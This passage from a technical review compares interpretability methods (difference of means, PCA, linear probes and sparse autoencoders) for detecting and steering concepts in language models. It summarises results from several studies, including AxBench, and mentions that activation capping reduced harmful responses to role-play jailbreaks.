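Lu and colleagues then estimated the same axis more directly from labels, by subtracting the average of the full role-play vectors from the average for the default assistant. The cosine similarity between this difference and PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. This is strong agreement, because random directions in so many dimensions would be nearly orthogonal. But the two vectors are not interchangeable, since a similarity of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

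In steering tests, PC1 and the difference of means had similar effects. The difference of means did better in a test of *activation capping*, which raises an activation's projection on the axis to a minimum value whenever it falls below it:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(v^\top h - \tau,\, 0).$$

Here $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ is the minimum. Capping along the difference of means at several layers cut harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four capability tests. Capping along PC1 prevented fewer harmful responses.

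PC1 also failed in a fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, where the default assistant was not at either end of it, so Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of means for other models. PC1 depends on which roles are in the list, and a list of only office jobs might have produced a different main axis. But when Lu and colleagues replaced the roles with 240 character traits, PC1 again separated assistant-like traits from the rest, so the result does not depend on one particular list. The study compares two linear methods, so it supports using simple methods on well-chosen averages but doesn't show that an SAE would have found less.

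### Probes on raw activations and on SAE features

SAE coefficients are computed from the activation, so they cannot add information about a concept. They could still make the concept easier to learn, especially from few or unreliable examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 two-class data sets, with tasks ranging from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another.

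All the probes used activations from the last token of each text at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes were sparse probes on 16 or 128 features. The baselines used the raw activation and included logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The metric was the *AUC*, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

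Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the best validation score on each data set and recorded its test score, because trying many SAEs and reporting the best test score would have favoured the SAEs. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, they chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 data sets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC.

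Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAE probes under harder conditions. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5 to 95%, and found no meaningful average improvement from SAE probes at any setting. When they flipped up to half the training labels and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the SAE probe did no better. The results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B.

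SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on eight data sets where the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. One SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English text, but 0.64 in French text.

According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found that SAE probes had a small advantage on a single data set when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text instead of its value at the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the effect on a random sample of their data sets. SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of data sets when both used only the last token, and on 19.6% when only the SAE probes could use the whole text. Adding a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to reduced the figure to 8.7%, so most of the apparent gain had come from giving the SAE probes more text.

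Gallifant and colleagues also found that SAE probes did better on safety-related data, but their SAE probes used whole texts while their baselines used one token. They also converted each SAE coefficient to on or off, which did not help significantly when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that better-tuned SAE probes might still outperform the baselines, but argue that the baselines should then be tuned as carefully.

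A probe can also use only the first few principal components. In the two-class example, two components are enough for full accuracy at either value of $a$. Kantamneni and colleagues allowed up to 100 components and chose the number on validation data. Logistic regression on the full activation most often had the highest test AUC, which suggests that some concepts depend partly on later components. Regularisation could also explain part of the difference, because only the full regression used it.

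Nonlinear probes may add little too. In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) used activations of Pythia-70M to predict how complex a text was on a scale from 0 to 10. A linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the complexity scores, compared with 0.74 for a small neural network and 0.71 for boosted trees. All three were trained on 250,000 texts, so a lack of data probably didn't hold back the nonlinear methods. But this is one property in a very small model, and the complexity scores came from another language model.

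### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods on steering as well as detection. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, so each had a matching feature. For every concept, a language model wrote 72 training responses that expressed it, and the Gemma models supplied 72 ordinary ones. The detection test also included misleading examples that used related words in a different sense.

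For steering, the models answered general instructions while each method pushed them towards the concept. As in the MFA steering tests, GPT-4o-mini rated each answer for concept and fluency, but here it also rated how well the answer followed the instruction. A zero on any of the three made the overall score zero. The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | What it needs for each concept | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
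|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | Description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by labels | Labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | Labelled examples | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature chosen by description | Description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
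| PCA | Positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The difference of means beat SAEs at both detecting concepts and steering, although its steering score was still low. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well, which is expected if the best direction for detecting a concept is not the best one for changing it. ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both purposes, came closest to prompting.

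The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words in the text, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. Most of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from how features were chosen. Choosing them by their labels instead of their published descriptions raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

PCA scored poorly more because of its inputs than because of a general weakness in the method. Wu and colleagues fitted it to tokens from the positive examples only, after subtracting their mean. In the two-class example, this would leave a variance of 1 along the concept axis however large $a$ was, so PC1 would always be the unrelated direction. Real positive examples also contain tokens that don't express the concept, which restores some of the contrast. Including the negative examples made no significant difference,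 perhaps because individual tokens still differed much more in other ways. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over whole sets of answers.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAEs' results partly reflected poor automatic descriptions of their features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?*, using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each question with its topics. They looked for SAE features in Gemma-2-9B that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others. They kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs, dropping rare tags and features with little effect on the model's output. Then they steered with each feature, using its tag as the target concept.

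On several forums, these features scored roughly 0.6 on the 9B model. In AxBench, SAEs had scored 0.14 to 0.19 on that model, while LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with a small number of extra weights, had scored about 0.6. Prompting still did better. Filtering features by their effect on output helped only modestly, so features selected for matching a topic also tended to steer the model towards it.

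This is good evidence that AxBench underestimated what the best SAE features can do, but it does not show that SAEs beat a difference of means. The LoRA and difference-of-means scores came from AxBench's own concepts, while the new SAE scores came from topics for which the SAE had a well-matched feature. Those topics were probably easier too, since prompting also scored higher on them. A direct test would compute the difference of means from the same tagged posts, so that both methods use the same labels and have the same target.

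### Concepts without labels

The supervised baselines need a named concept, while PCA and SAEs do not. So if a probe beats an SAE at detecting sentiment, that isn't evidence about whether the SAE can suggest something unexpected. The natural baseline for suggesting unexpected concepts is PCA, with people or a language model inspecting its components the same way they inspect the SAE's features. PCA can compete even with a much richer unsupervised method. For example, it beat the mixture of factor analysers on Llama's multiple-choice task.

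A linear method can also provide the first clue to structure in the activations. Lu and colleagues noticed the contrast between the assistant and all other characters in PC1, without having labelled it in advance. They then used a difference of means to define it more reliably.

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for discoveries of this kind in their own data. In a data set of human and AI-written text, a strongly predictive SAE feature responded mainly to punctuation, which led them to find that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. An ordinary probe would have given the same clue, because it also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. The SAE feature was quicker to interpret because public catalogues already list examples for each feature.

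The strongest case for SAEs came from CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the labels did look ungrammatical. Logistic regression also flagged such sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, the SAE feature agreed with the majority vote considerably more often than logistic regression did.

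This is probably because the SAE learned the feature without seeing the labels, whereas the regression learned to reproduce some of their errors. But over all the sentences, the feature and the regression agreed with the majority about equally often, so the feature must have done worse where the original labels were right. The feature would be more useful for finding suspicious labels than for replacing the classifier.
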